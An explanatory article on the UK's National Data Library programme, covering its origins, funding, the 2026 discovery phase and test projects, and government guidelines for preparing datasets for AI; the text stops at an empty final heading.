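# The UK National Data Library: its discovery phase and the data projects launched in January 2026

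## What the National Data Library is and where it came from

The National Data Library (NDL) is a UK government programme to make public sector data easier to find, join up and use, including by AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the programme, published a progress update, *National Data Library* (2026), on 26 January 2026. In it, DSIT reported that it had completed the "discovery phase", the research done before anything is built. It also announced five small test projects, or "kickstarters", on energy bills, health-related paperwork, adult social care, legal guidance for small businesses, and weather data. It put the programme's total funding at over £100 million.

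Since 2026 the name has also referred to a website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the central unit that builds shared digital services, has remade the government's open data website, data.gov.uk, and renamed it the National Data Library. The programme is wider than the website, since some of the test projects involve personal records that could not be published on a public website.

### From manifesto pledge to action plan

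The idea came from think tanks before the 2024 general election. Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy* credits Onward, a centre-right think tank that wanted a British data library where start-ups and scientists could get the data they need to build AI models. Labour used the name in its manifesto, but its pledge did not mention AI. Labour's library would "bring together existing research programmes and help deliver data-driven public services", with strong safeguards and benefits for the whole public, as Emma Gordon noted in *The new UK Government wants a National Data Library* (2024). A longer Labour statement, in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny*, named accredited researchers and innovators as the intended users and promised that a minister would be accountable for the library.

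Labour had not worked out the details. When an MP asked for the budget and timetable in July 2024, the minister Feryal Clark replied only that DSIT was planning both, according to *Research* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. That autumn's Budget document promised researchers and businesses "simple, ethical and secure access to public data assets", and this time the government mentioned AI, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT confirms work on National Data Library*.

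About five months after the election, the newsletter writer James O'Malley, in *Nobody knows what the National Data Library is (not even the government)*, described asking well-placed people what the library would be and getting no clear answer. He found several incompatible designs in circulation:

- Onward wanted a body that would acquire datasets from across the public sector and clean them up for AI training. Anonymised NHS scans in one consistent format were an example.
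- Gordon, who directs Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK), a public body that helps academics use government records, wanted secure computing environments for research.
- London's chief digital officer was building a city data library in which each organisation kept its own data and a central portal told users where to find it.

A portal can be cheap and needs little new legislation, while a body that gathers and cleans medical scans needs money, specialist staff and a legal right to hold the scans.

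DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) gave the library its first detailed list of tasks. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wrote it at the request of Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary. Clifford argued that AI developers need high-quality data, and that data absent from the training sets of current models is especially valuable. Public and scientific datasets might therefore matter a great deal. Seven of his 50 recommendations concern data.

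DSIT reported on progress a year later in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update. The update groups results by theme, so the pairings in the right-hand column below are approximate.

| No. | What Clifford recommended | Nearest result DSIT reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Rapidly identify at least five high-impact public datasets to open to AI researchers and innovators | A health data service in preparation; a store of school curriculum material |
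| 8 | Shape what data the government collects, and hold open calls for ideas | A first open call |
| 9 | Publish guidelines on releasing open government data for AI | Guidelines now public |
| 10 | Offer computing power together with access to proprietary datasets | Plans to connect supercomputers in Bristol and Edinburgh to data facilities |
| 11 | Build systems for collecting public data and pay for new datasets | Work on new public sector datasets, with no list |
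| 12 | Reward researchers and companies that curate and open private datasets | Powers and £36 million for schemes through which customers can share data about themselves |
| 13 | Create a copyright-cleared set of British media for AI training, for licensing abroad | A pilot marketplace with 12 cultural institutions |

Progress on recommendation 7, the closest to the idea of a library, seems limited. Clifford asked for five datasets, and DSIT named two initiatives. One, the curriculum store, dates from September 2024, four months before his plan. The other, the Health Data Research Service, was not due to begin delivery until December 2026 and has its own funding of up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity.

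The government accepted recommendations 7 to 12 and partly accepted 13. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), DSIT promised further details on the first six by summer 2025. In January 2026, it again promised more details on the library, this time for spring 2026.

### The money

The library had a budget of £9.6 million for the 2025/26 financial year, according to a written answer of 18 June 2025 in Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). The same month, DSIT announced over £100 million for the programme as part of the government's Industrial Strategy, according to the UK government's *Platforms to share and use data*.

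That larger sum is part of the £1.9 billion that DSIT received for digital work across government over the spending review period. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £1.2 billion of the £1.9 billion was new money. The library's share is a little over 5% of the allocation, which must also pay for the GOV.UK App and Wallet, AI tools for the public sector and the replacement of old computer systems. (The Treasury gave DSIT a separate £1.9 billion for broadband and mobile coverage.) If DSIT spread £100 million evenly over three or four years, the library would get between £25 million and £33 million a year, roughly three times its 2025/26 budget.

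The government does not appear to have published a breakdown of the £100 million. The Treasury's summary of DSIT's settlement has no figure for the library. In October 2025 an MP asked what DSIT would do with the extra £1.2 billion. The minister, Ian Murray, gave only the department's total of £65 billion and its split between capital and day-to-day spending (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). In its annual report for 2025-26, DSIT (2026) charted £554 million for "modernising and reforming the work of government functions" but gave no separate figure for the library. Think Digital Partners' *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (2026) reported a £117.2 million increase for GDS, but that covers the whole organisation.

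The OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) lists one contract, worth £650,000, which went to the company esynergy in November 2025 for a design of the library's technical architecture. Outsiders cannot tell from any of this how much of the £100 million is for the website, for the test projects and for the departments that would have to improve their data.

### Who does what

DSIT set the policy, held the budget and employed the library team until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over its digital and data work. GDS, which was part of DSIT, leads the kickstarter projects and runs the website.

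The data stays with the bodies that collect it, including government departments, local councils, the Met Office (the national weather service) and the National Archives. The OECD calls this a federated model, in which the library provides shared ways to access the data instead of gathering it in one place. For instance, a council can publish a dataset on the website by linking to the council's own site, as the Government Digital Service's *About the National Data Library* explains.

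A federated library avoids the risks of a single large database, but it depends on the cooperation of the data holders. *The National Data Library roadmap* (Government Digital Service, 2026), which covers the website, puts "mandating data publication or standards across government" out of scope. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, O'Malley asked Murray whether he would have a way to pressure other departments, and the minister answered that the approach was "more carrot than stick". He expected departments to take part because better data would save them money and improve their services.

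### Three kinds of data

Much of the confusion about the library comes from the word "data", which covers material with very different technical and legal needs.

Open data is data that anyone may download and reuse under a free licence, and it normally contains no personal information. Murray's example was the data that Transport for London releases to the public. The technology can be simple, such as a file on a website or a service that other software can query. The main legal instrument is a licence, such as the Open Government Licence, which covers much of the material on data.gov.uk and lets people republish it if they meet certain conditions.

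Departments also hold personal data, which they need to run services. For example, different parts of the public sector hold records of a household's earnings, benefits and energy use. Nobody proposes to publish such records, but sharing them between public bodies requires secure systems and a lawful basis. That basis is often an information-sharing power, a legal provision that lets named public bodies exchange data for a stated purpose. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, DSIT said that data protection law, including people's rights over their personal data, would guide its approach to the library.

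A third arrangement gives only approved researchers access to sensitive data. Researchers analyse the genetic and clinical data in the National Genomics Research Library on a secure cloud platform that Genomics England runs. Since 2018, ADR UK has arranged secure access to administrative data, the records that public bodies create through their work. Such access needs a controlled computing environment and a process for approving people and their projects.

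Murray divided government data differently, into open data, personal data, internal government data and data that the government could sell. He acknowledged to O'Malley that there was no rule yet for deciding which data should be free and which the government should charge for, though he wanted as much as possible to be open.

### Metadata, APIs and data linking

Metadata is information that describes a dataset, such as its source, its date, its units and the meaning of each column. Without it, readers can't tell whether a column headed "temp" is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a search engine has little information to match to a query. Most of the website's entries arrive through "harvesters", programs that collect listings automatically from other sites. GDS found that its old harvesting software limited how much accurate metadata it could collect, which made data harder to find.

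An API (application programming interface) is a defined way for one computer program to request data from another. A flood-warning app, for example, can use an API to get the latest river levels every few minutes, rather than relying on a downloaded spreadsheet of yesterday's levels. According to GDS, many users of the website want data through APIs and have trouble finding it there.

Data linking means matching records that different bodies hold about the same person, household or place. If the bodies use the same reference number, matching is easy. Otherwise they have to compare names, addresses and dates of birth. They may then miss a match because someone has moved house or spelled a name differently, or merge the records of two people with similar details. An existing government programme, Better Outcomes through Linked Data, connects records from the Ministry of Justice, police forces,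 health bodies and other organisations to improve services and inform policy.

### Discovery, alpha and beta

UK government digital projects usually move through set stages. In discovery, a team studies the problem, the people who have it and the legal and technical constraints, and may conclude that the project should stop. In alpha, the team tests possible solutions, often with rough prototypes. In beta, it builds a working service and tries it with invited users (private beta), then with anyone who wants to take part (public beta). For example, DSIT moved the GOV.UK App into public beta in July 2025.

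"Discovery" has two meanings for the library. DSIT finished the discovery for the whole programme by January 2026, but the individual projects have their own discoveries, some of which were still running after that date. In its January update, DSIT wrote that it had launched the five projects and that each one "will explore" or "will test" an idea. Other accounts were less clear about the difference. Computer Weekly's *UK government's National Data Library works up steam* reported that DSIT "has run five projects", and the OECD counted the five among the activities of a discovery phase that ended in 2025.

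## What the discovery phase did and what was announced in January 2026

DSIT listed the discovery phase's activities in its January update. Officials commissioned research on public attitudes, talked to outside organisations, read other people's proposals and brought together the chief data officers of government departments. They also studied existing data-sharing schemes, assessed data.gov.uk and looked at how four other countries use public sector data. DSIT said almost nothing about what they learned. In spring 2026, after the phase had ended, the government published one set of findings on public attitudes and another on the state of data.gov.uk.

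### What the public made of the idea

DSIT hired the research company Ipsos to find out how people would react to the National Data Library. For its *National Data Library Report* (2026), Ipsos spoke to 79 people in February and March 2025. Sixty-nine of them joined two-hour online focus groups, with four groups in England and two in each of the other UK nations. The other ten were "digitally excluded" and might have struggled to join online, so Ipsos interviewed them by telephone.

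The focus group moderators first asked what the words "National Data Library" brought to mind. They then explained the proposal for a catalogue of data held across government. It would put approved users in touch with the organisations holding the data, and each organisation would keep its own data and agree the terms of access. Finally, they described three hypothetical uses: the government licensing detailed maps to technology companies, linking anonymised records about individuals for its own analysts, and sharing data with companies building AI tools to mark schoolwork.

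To many participants in Ipsos's research, "library" suggested a place where anyone could look at anything, and they imagined a single store of everyone's personal records. One called it "a hacker's dream". They felt better once they heard that the data would stay with separate departments, but some soon went back to talking about a central database. Participants also said the name "National Data Library" did not fit the purpose. The government gave that name to data.gov.uk 15 months after Ipsos finished its fieldwork.

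Participants generally assumed that departments already shared a lot of data about them, and were surprised to hear that departments share very little. Some refused to believe it. Others were disappointed, because they had spent time giving the same details to one service after another. Participants most easily saw the value of sharing data in health care, where a hospital could see a GP's notes in an emergency. But one person in Wales, who had lost benefits after the tax authority wrongly recorded them as employed, saw a risk that one office's mistake could spread to others.

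People judged a use of data mainly by its purpose, and they guessed the purpose from who was asking. They were fairly comfortable with public bodies and cautiously open to universities and charities. They strongly opposed access for private companies, which they expected to sell the data or use it only for profit. The example of AI marking raised worries that teachers would lose their jobs and poorer schools would fall behind. These views are awkward for the programme, since Clifford's plan presented the library as a way to get better data to AI developers.

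Participants wanted safeguards including anonymised data wherever possible, vetting of users, audits by an independent body and a right to opt out. They also wanted to check their own records for errors. Ipsos noted that participants had thought little about how an opt-out would work in practice.

A sample of 79 people can't represent the whole country, and Ipsos warned readers not to treat the results as statistics. Of the 79, 44 thought it more important to protect personal data, while 32 thought public services should share it. Earlier survey research that Ipsos cited found a closer split, with 35% supporting sharing between departments if it improved services and 39% opposing it whatever the benefit.

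Many of the fears apply to the test projects that would join up personal records, but not to the website that later took the library's name. The website carries only non-personal, aggregated data, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). Ipsos did not ask about the test projects.

### The old website and other people's experience

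The assessment of data.gov.uk found that the site was poorly maintained. At least a quarter of its links led to error pages, according to *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026), a post on the official blog Data in government. Many datasets had last been updated years earlier, by organisations that no longer exist. The site's team blamed underinvestment, especially since 2017, and a policy of leaving every publishing decision to the organisations that owned the data.

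This part of the discovery led GDS to start selecting useful datasets and presenting them by theme, an approach it calls curation. Curation helps people find the good data but does little to improve the rest. If the problem came from leaving everything to data owners, it is odd that the library still cannot require them to publish or maintain data.

The other inputs are harder to judge. The OECD put the number of organisations consulted at over 200, but DSIT's update does not give this figure. DSIT wrote that it had identified what helped and hindered existing data-sharing schemes, but did not name any of these factors.

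For a separate study, Global Government Forum, a publisher that covers civil services, interviewed 12 permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in UK government departments. Several agreed that the law is rarely the main obstacle to sharing data, and that officials hold back because they fear the risks and have no clear incentive. If they are right, new legal powers would not be enough. A department that cleans up its data pays for the work, but the savings may well go to a different department. Global Government Forum reported that the permanent secretaries were optimistic about the library but wanted to know what it would look like in practice and how they could contribute.

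DSIT named Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and the Netherlands as examples of best practice but did not say what it had learned from any of them.

### The architecture contract

DSIT awarded esynergy the design contract on 17 November 2025 for £548,200, according to the award notice on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025). The work was due to end on 18 May 2026. The OECD's figure of £650,000 was the most GDS would spend. It included £100,000 for a possible three-month extension, according to the tender text in Stotles' *National Data Library Data Architecture Design*.

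In that tender, GDS said that whenever a new benefit or service needs people's addresses, officials either go to great effort to get the data for that one occasion or ask the public for it again. GDS wanted a design in which services could reuse trusted versions of such "foundational" data. It would start with a limited set of valuable datasets, and the first users would be data teams inside the public sector. This is closer to shared infrastructure than to a website of open data for businesses and researchers.

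The contractors were to join a GDS team of about nine people. GDS expected them to show that any council or other department affected by their plans supported those plans. A council of chief data officers from across government also had to endorse anything that affected work outside DSIT.

GDS classed the contract as alpha work, so part of the programme had moved past discovery before DSIT declared discovery complete. In January 2026 esynergy was about two months into the six-month contract. GDS had asked for an architecture it could publish by the end of March 2026, but does not appear to have published one.

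### The designs proposed by outside bodies

By early 2025, The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, had counted at least 18 reports and blogs about the library. DSIT named five of the organisations whose work it had reviewed.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes better use of data, began with how AI systems handle government information. In one of two experiments the ODI described in February 2025, researchers used a technique called machine unlearning to remove the influence of gov.uk websites from several AI models. The models' inaccuracy rose by 42.6%, and they gave wrong information about whether people could claim Child Benefit.

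The other experiment tested whether models could recall particular statistics from data.gov.uk. They gave the official figures correctly in only 5 of 195 queries, even though Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, had collected 13,556 pages from the site. A model that can look up a figure in a live database does not need to recall it, so the result seems a better argument for making statistics easy to query than for adding more of them to training data.

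The ODI's technical proposal came from Meroño-Peñuela, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science*. They advised the government to connect existing tools and standards instead of building new ones. On top of the library they would add a layer of services for AI:

- **Descriptions that computers can read.** A program could tell from a dataset's description who controls the data, what they collected it for and whether the licence allows changes.
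- **Automatic analysis.** Software would examine the contents of a dataset for outliers, bias and links to other data, and add the results to its description.
- **Dashboards.** These would score datasets on how ready they are for AI, so that managers could see where the problems were.

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, wrote its proposal with The Entrepreneurs Network. *Governing in the Age of AI* argues that combining government datasets takes too long because anyone who tries faces a tangle of systems and has to get approval case by case. The institute wanted a single secure route to linked data, with the legal, technical and governance arrangements already in place.

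Public Digital, a consultancy, focused more on the people who use public services. *Why the National Data Library could be a quiet revolution* (2025) gives the example of a family that applies for childcare support and also deals with benefits, housing or health services. The consultancy argued that the government has made many individual services simple, but that people's lives do not divide up by department.

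Wellcome and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public research funder, gave researchers who work with sensitive records a separate way to contribute by inviting technical white papers on how to build the library. In its paper, DARE UK, a programme that develops secure ways to use sensitive data in research, asked the government to connect existing secure research services and help them work together better.

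The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for technology start-ups, had more direct access to the programme. Its executive director, Dom Hallas, co-chaired the library's advisory group, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group*.

#### One store or many

By 2026 there was little dispute about where data should be kept. The ODI, the Tony Blair Institute and DARE UK all wanted it to stay with the organisations that hold it. Onward's earlier plan for a central collection had not prevailed.

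But "federated" covers many different designs. The ODI wanted common descriptions and analysis tools, the Tony Blair Institute wanted ready-made legal arrangements, and DARE UK wanted connections between secure computing systems. The website is much closer to a plain catalogue. In its October 2026 roadmap, the Government Digital Service excluded both data hosting and tools for exchanging data from its work.

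#### Which users come first

The proposals differ on whom the library should serve. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues had scientists in mind, as did DARE UK. The Tony Blair Institute wanted to serve AI innovators, policymakers and researchers, while Public Digital focused on families and other service users.

The choice affects what kind of data the library has to provide. A council helping a particular family needs records with names. A social scientist can usually work with linked records that have no names, and a company training an AI model wants a large body of data it can copy and keep. Serving all three well with a single system would be difficult. DSIT did not rank these users in January, and it chose test projects for several of them.

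#### Secure settings for sensitive data

Genomics England's secure platform is a trusted research environment (TRE), which approved researchers usually access remotely. The operator removes names and other direct identifiers from the data and provides the analysis software. Researchers can study the records but can't download them. Before researchers take away a table or chart, staff check that it doesn't reveal anything about an identifiable person.

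In a federated version, each environment keeps its own records, and approved researchers can run one analysis across several environments. This would help with questions that involve more than one department, such as how housing affects children's health. DARE UK called for this kind of national-scale research across different fields.

The people Ipsos interviewed knew little about TREs but found the idea reassuring. Some worried that a researcher working from home might take screenshots. Ipsos wrote in its report that this would not be possible. Software can block a screenshot, but it can't stop someone photographing the screen with a phone, so vetting people matters as well as the technology.

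TREs are of limited use for the rest of the library's work. Officials can't use one to send households help with energy bills, because it hides which households the data describes. AI developers can train models inside one if it has enough computing power. DSIT said researchers already do demanding AI work on the Genomics England platform. Taking a trained model out is harder, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

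O'Malley suggested that the library could become the entry point to such environments, but this is only a possibility so far. In its October roadmap, GDS listed helping people find data "beyond open data" as a long-term aim.

#### Who pays

For now, the taxpayer pays for the library through the £100 million programme. The ODI suggested tax incentives for companies that share data and a levy on AI-generated content to fund trusted sources of information. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues counted the commercial model as one of the four parts of a complete design but dealt only with technology and governance.

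Charging users would bring in money but could put off the start-ups and researchers the library is meant to help. Some of the people Ipsos spoke to liked the idea of the government selling anonymised data to pay for public services. But they were hostile to companies profiting from it, and it is hard to see who else would buy the data. In June 2026 Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told O'Malley that he expected the library to have "monetisation value" at a later stage. An opinion article in Computer Weekly listed the library's operating model among the unresolved questions, including whether it would be run as public infrastructure.

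### What the government published in January

On 26 January 2026 DSIT published its progress update and a press release about the five test projects. It had also published guidelines on preparing government datasets for AI and opened a survey for businesses, researchers and public bodies. The survey asked where better access to existing data, or creating new data, would help their work. DSIT planned to use the answers to decide which datasets to work on first. This is a little surprising, because DSIT had described the discovery phase as a way to understand "the biggest opportunities and priorities".

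The table combines DSIT's update with the UK government's press release of the same day, *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*.

| Project | Problem | Data holders named | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy bills | More than one in ten households need help with bills, but officials can't easily tell which | Departments for energy and for work and pensions; HM Revenue and Customs | None stated |
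| Health-related paperwork | People with long-term conditions and disabilities spend the equivalent of nine working days a year on it | None | None stated |
| Adult social care | Care providers, councils and researchers struggle to obtain or understand the data | Department of Health and Social Care | None stated |
| Legal guidance | Smaller businesses lose £13.6 billion a year by failing to deal with legal issues | The National Archives | AI systems would draw on the data to give guidance |
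| Weather | More than one in five businesses reported losing money to severe weather in 2024 | Met Office | Researchers would test converting data into formats for AI tools |

Only the legal and weather projects had a stated role for AI. The other three aim to get public bodies to share or combine information, an old problem that might not need AI. Academic researchers are among the intended users of the social care project but are not the main audience for any of the five, although their needs had shaped many of the outside proposals.

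DSIT was more confident in the press release than in the update, which is the better guide to what the government had committed to. In the press release, DSIT said it would bring together data from three departments "so those who need energy bill support most, get it". In the update, it said the project would explore whether connecting the data could make those households easier to identify. DSIT also promised in the press release a social care service that "will gather, analyse and share essential data", but in the update it described a test that might not prove workable.

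Work on the projects had begun before the January announcement. The architecture tender, which closed in September 2025, mentioned a kickstarters team that was already looking for first uses of the library.

### The Creative Content Exchange

In the same press release, the government announced a pilot of the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural material. The 12 institutions taking part include the Natural History Museum, the V&A, the National Library of Scotland and the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew. They would test several ways of charging technology companies, AI developers and other customers, and the government hoped to have a pilot platform running by summer 2026. The pilot belongs to a separate research programme, but it came from the same part of Clifford's plan as much of the library's work.

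The Exchange is more modest than the national collection of training material Clifford recommended, because each institution would offer its own material for sale.

The Exchange's pilot began while the law on AI and copyright was still unsettled. In December 2024 the government had consulted on letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Many musicians, writers and publishers objected that this would let companies use their work without paying, and that they would have to police that use themselves. The government promised that the Exchange would respect the rights of creators and copyright owners.

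The outcome of that argument affects what the institutions can sell. If developers need permission to train on a work, a licence is valuable and the Exchange gives them a convenient place to buy one. If the law lets them use most published works for free, the institutions can still charge for things that are hard to copy from a website, such as high-resolution scans and expert descriptions. A museum also may not own the copyright in everything it holds. For example, a photographer may still own the copyright in a photograph, and the museum would need their agreement before licensing it.

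The National Archives would supply legal data for the small-business project and digitised collections for the Exchange, so it is likely to be an early test of what a public body should give away or charge for.

### Were six of the seven recommendations delivered?

On 10 February 2026, two weeks after the update, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer in the House of Lords that the government had delivered six of the Action Plan's seven recommendations on data. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave two examples.

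One was recommendation 9, to publish guidelines on releasing government data for AI. The government had published them, so the claim is fair.

The other was recommendation 7, on opening at least five high-impact datasets. As evidence, Lloyd cited details of the kickstarter projects, which she described as "making high-impact datasets available to AI researchers and innovators". There were five projects, matching Clifford's number, but they are not five datasets. The energy project involves tax and benefit records, which nobody has proposed giving to AI developers. Only the legal and weather projects resemble what Clifford proposed, and in January the government had promised only to explore how to make their data suitable for AI.

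Lloyd did not say which recommendation was still outstanding, but for the total to reach six, at least three of recommendations 10 to 13 must count as delivered. For those four, DSIT reported mostly plans, funding and unspecified work, and the Creative Content Exchange had not opened. "Delivered" therefore seems to have meant that the government had started something relevant, even if developers could not yet use the data.

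### The details promised for spring

As of January, in addition to the details DSIT had promised for spring 2026, the government planned to share its vision for the library early in the year and publish a strategic roadmap for public sector data in April, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government roadmap outlines next steps for digital transformation*.

No full design for the library appears to have followed. Instead, the government released several smaller pieces:

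- In March, it redesigned part of data.gov.uk and published a roadmap for the website.
- In April, it published the Ipsos research, more than a year after the fieldwork.
- In June, GDS issued a policy that requires departments to identify, record and report their most important data, as Horton (2026), in *Government orders departments to treat data as a strategic asset*, reported.
- Also in June, the government renamed the website and announced another kickstarter, on support for young children.

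Murray gave perhaps the fullest account of the overall plan in his interview with O'Malley that month. He described the library as "the top skin for what we've already got". He said the government would first repair the existing datasets and make them work together, then add more data and a way to search across it. After that, companies could use the library to develop products. He gave no dates or costs for any of these stages.

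In July, the UK government still listed sharing its vision for the library as a future plan, with a date of "early 2026". The closest thing to the promised document is the website roadmap, which GDS updated in October. The roadmap covers search, technical repairs and publishing tools in some detail, but GDS describes its long-term items as "aims rather than confirmed commitments".

Some of the discovery work continued after January. In September 2026, *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards, 2026) described a small discovery team that had spent the past year identifying the foundational data that public services need. GDS had hired esynergy to help with the same problem, and ten months after that contract began, officials were still working out which data to cover.

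## How government data is prepared for AI

DSIT published *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) on 19 January, a week before it announced the five test projects. Baroness Lloyd later counted the guidelines among DSIT's finished work. DSIT wrote them for the specialists who prepare data and the policy officials who decide how departments may use it.

Departments mostly collect data to run services, report on them or comply with rules. DSIT found that they had sometimes given less thought to reuse, so the data is often held in separate systems with patchy documentation. Staff who know a dataset can work around the gaps because they remember, for example, that a rule changed in 2019 or that one office fills in the form differently, but an AI system has only the file and any description that comes with it.

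According to DSIT, whether data is "AI-ready" depends on what the AI will be used for. A table of monthly totals may be adequate for a chatbot that answers questions about trends but useless for training a system to detect fraud.

### The Open Data Institute's framework

DSIT based its guidelines on a framework that the ODI published in May 2025. ODI researchers later described the framework in a journal article, *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026). They compared eight earlier frameworks and found none that gave practical instructions to publishers in every field. The FAIR principles, the best known of the eight, call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The researchers thought this was a good goal, but said the principles left publishers to work out the steps.

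Their own framework has 13 requirements in three groups:

- The dataset itself should follow the standards of its field and use terms consistently, so that "USA" in one row doesn't become "United States" in another. Publishers should also report imbalances in what the data covers, protect personal information and choose a format that AI tools can process.
- The metadata should be readable by software and come attached to the data. It should cover the dataset's size and structure, its origin and past versions, and any legal or ethical limits on its use.
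- The surrounding infrastructure should include a website that people can search easily, an API and a record of changes between versions.

Majithia and colleagues demonstrated the framework on Re-LAION-2B, a huge public collection of images paired with text from the web. The collection met the requirement on standards, partly because every entry has a standard language code. It failed on personal information because its makers had not explicitly dealt with faces and car number plates. A single overall score could have hidden that failure.

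DSIT rearranged these ideas into four "pillars", one of which is about the organisation that holds the data. The ODI's framework mostly covers what a publisher should do to a dataset, but DSIT also asked whether the publisher has the staff, money and authority to do it.

### What a data publisher should do

DSIT set out example tasks for each pillar at five stages of a dataset's life. This table condenses them.

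| Stage | Technical optimisation | Data and metadata quality | Organisation and infrastructure | Legal, security and ethical compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Set performance targets | Define "accurate" and "complete" for this data | Check staff skills and tools | Confirm a lawful basis and an ethical purpose |
| Planning | Choose file formats | Set metadata standards | Name the people responsible | Design security and access rules |
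| Acquisition | Build reliable APIs | Check the quality of the source | Coordinate data collection | Check the origin and licence of outside data |
| Preparation | Set the level of detail | Clean the data and record its history | Document every change | Remove or disguise identities |
| Provision | Make sure systems can cope with demand | Release the data | List it in a catalogue | Enforce the access rules |

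#### Technical optimisation

A program should be able to get the data it needs without a person's help. DSIT recommended APIs, with bulk downloads for users who need a whole dataset. Publishers should also number each version of a table's structure and warn users before withdrawing an old one. Otherwise, renaming a column could break every program that relies on it.

DSIT wanted APIs to limit how many requests a user can make in a given time. The National Archives had told the department that bots and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can cause sudden surges in demand. But Majithia and colleagues warned that very low limits hold back AI projects that need a lot of data quickly. DSIT did not suggest what the limit should be.

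Its advice on file formats was less clear. It listed CSV, a plain-text format for tables, among the modern formats publishers should use, but elsewhere said CSV is best avoided for complex or large-scale AI. For that work it preferred formats like Parquet, which stores each column separately so a program can read only the columns it needs. A council with a 200-row table can probably keep using CSV.

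#### Data and metadata quality

Each dataset should have a quality plan with a named owner, who tracks measures such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. DSIT put accuracy ahead of completeness, so a dataset can have gaps as long as the values it contains are right. How fresh the data must be depends on its use. Fraud detection may need it immediately, while monthly updates are enough for strategic planning.

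A gap does little harm if users can recognise it. Suppose a column headed "val" holds three entries, 10, 12 and 9999, and the organisation that made the table used 9999 to mean "missing". A program that takes all three literally gets this average:

(10 + 12 + 9999) ÷ 3 ≈ 3,340

If the metadata explains the code, the program can leave out the third entry:

(10 + 12) ÷ 2 = 11

The file is the same in both cases.

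A capable AI model might well identify 9999 as a code, because it is so far from the other numbers. A zero in a column of rainfall readings would be harder to interpret, because it could mean a dry day or a broken gauge.

Where publishers put the explanation also matters. America's DataHub, a US project on government data, found that descriptions were often scattered across column headings, web pages and PDF documents. Even advanced software needed a person's help to combine them correctly.

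One way to avoid this is a standard format for metadata. The Open Data Institute (ODI) favours Croissant, which describes datasets in a form that machine-learning software can read. The ODI says Hugging Face and Kaggle, two large platforms for sharing AI datasets, already use Croissant. DSIT gave two more general standards as examples, Dublin Core and DCAT.

DSIT also asked publishers to record why they collected the data and what rules shaped it. NHS leaders, for example, told DSIT that they distinguish information for treating a particular patient from information that others may reuse only in aggregated form. Recording this distinction could stop a developer from building the wrong kind of tool.

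#### Organisation and infrastructure

Someone has to be responsible for a dataset's quality, decide who can access it and deal with incidents. DSIT also wanted departments to publish a log of changes and give users somewhere to ask questions.

Data owners often lack the power to enforce standards or get money for repairs. Esynergy, the company then designing the library's architecture, told DSIT that holding people accountable fails when they lack authority.

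This pillar also covers working with data that an organisation can't hand over. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. The NHS suggested this method for research that uses patient records from several places.

#### Legal, security and ethical compliance

Before using personal data, a department should record its lawful basis and, where required, assess the risks to people's privacy. It should use no more data than it needs, disguise identities where possible, encrypt the files and keep a log of who opens them. Publishers should also describe the data's acceptable uses and known biases.

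Legal work can take longer than technical work. Before one DSIT team could use AI to analyse responses to public consultations, it needed more than a year to align the privacy notices of several departments.

### Raw, cleaned and summarised layers

DSIT advised departments to keep their data in three layers, which it called bronze, silver and gold. The bronze layer holds the data as it arrived. To make the silver layer, software corrects errors and puts dates and other values into consistent formats. It might also replace a code like 9999 with a proper marker for missing data. The gold layer contains totals, averages and other summaries for a particular purpose.

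Summaries suit dashboards, where managers want a few figures they can compare, but they are poor training data because they leave out the variation a model needs to learn from. For example, two benefit offices might each take an average of 20 days to settle a claim, but one takes 20 days over every claim while the other settles half in 2 days and half in 38. The offices look the same on a dashboard, and a model trained on the averages could not learn which claims take longest because the data no longer includes individual claims.

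DSIT therefore wanted developers to train models on bronze or silver data. Gold data can still be useful once a model is running. For example, an assistant that answers questions about average waiting times needs the figure shown on the dashboard.

Summaries can also hide mistakes. If nobody deals with the 9999 before calculating the average, the gold table will contain 3,340 with no sign of where that figure came from. An analyst would have to go back to an earlier layer to find the error.

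Detailed data about people is the most useful for training models but the hardest to release, because a record may identify someone even without a name. Detailed traffic counts raise fewer privacy problems. The library's website has only aggregated data, so by DSIT's reasoning much of its material about people is better for looking up facts than for training models.

One alternative is synthetic data, made-up records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses it when staff can't easily access real data. Another is to remove personal details, but the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) found that this risked making its data less useful.

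DSIT cited Microsoft's documentation for Azure Databricks, a paid data platform, as a source for the three-layer design, and it thanked Microsoft and Databricks for their help with the guidelines. Departments can use the design with other software. A small public body with a few spreadsheets may only need to keep the original files and record what it changed.

### Embeddings and retrieval-augmented generation

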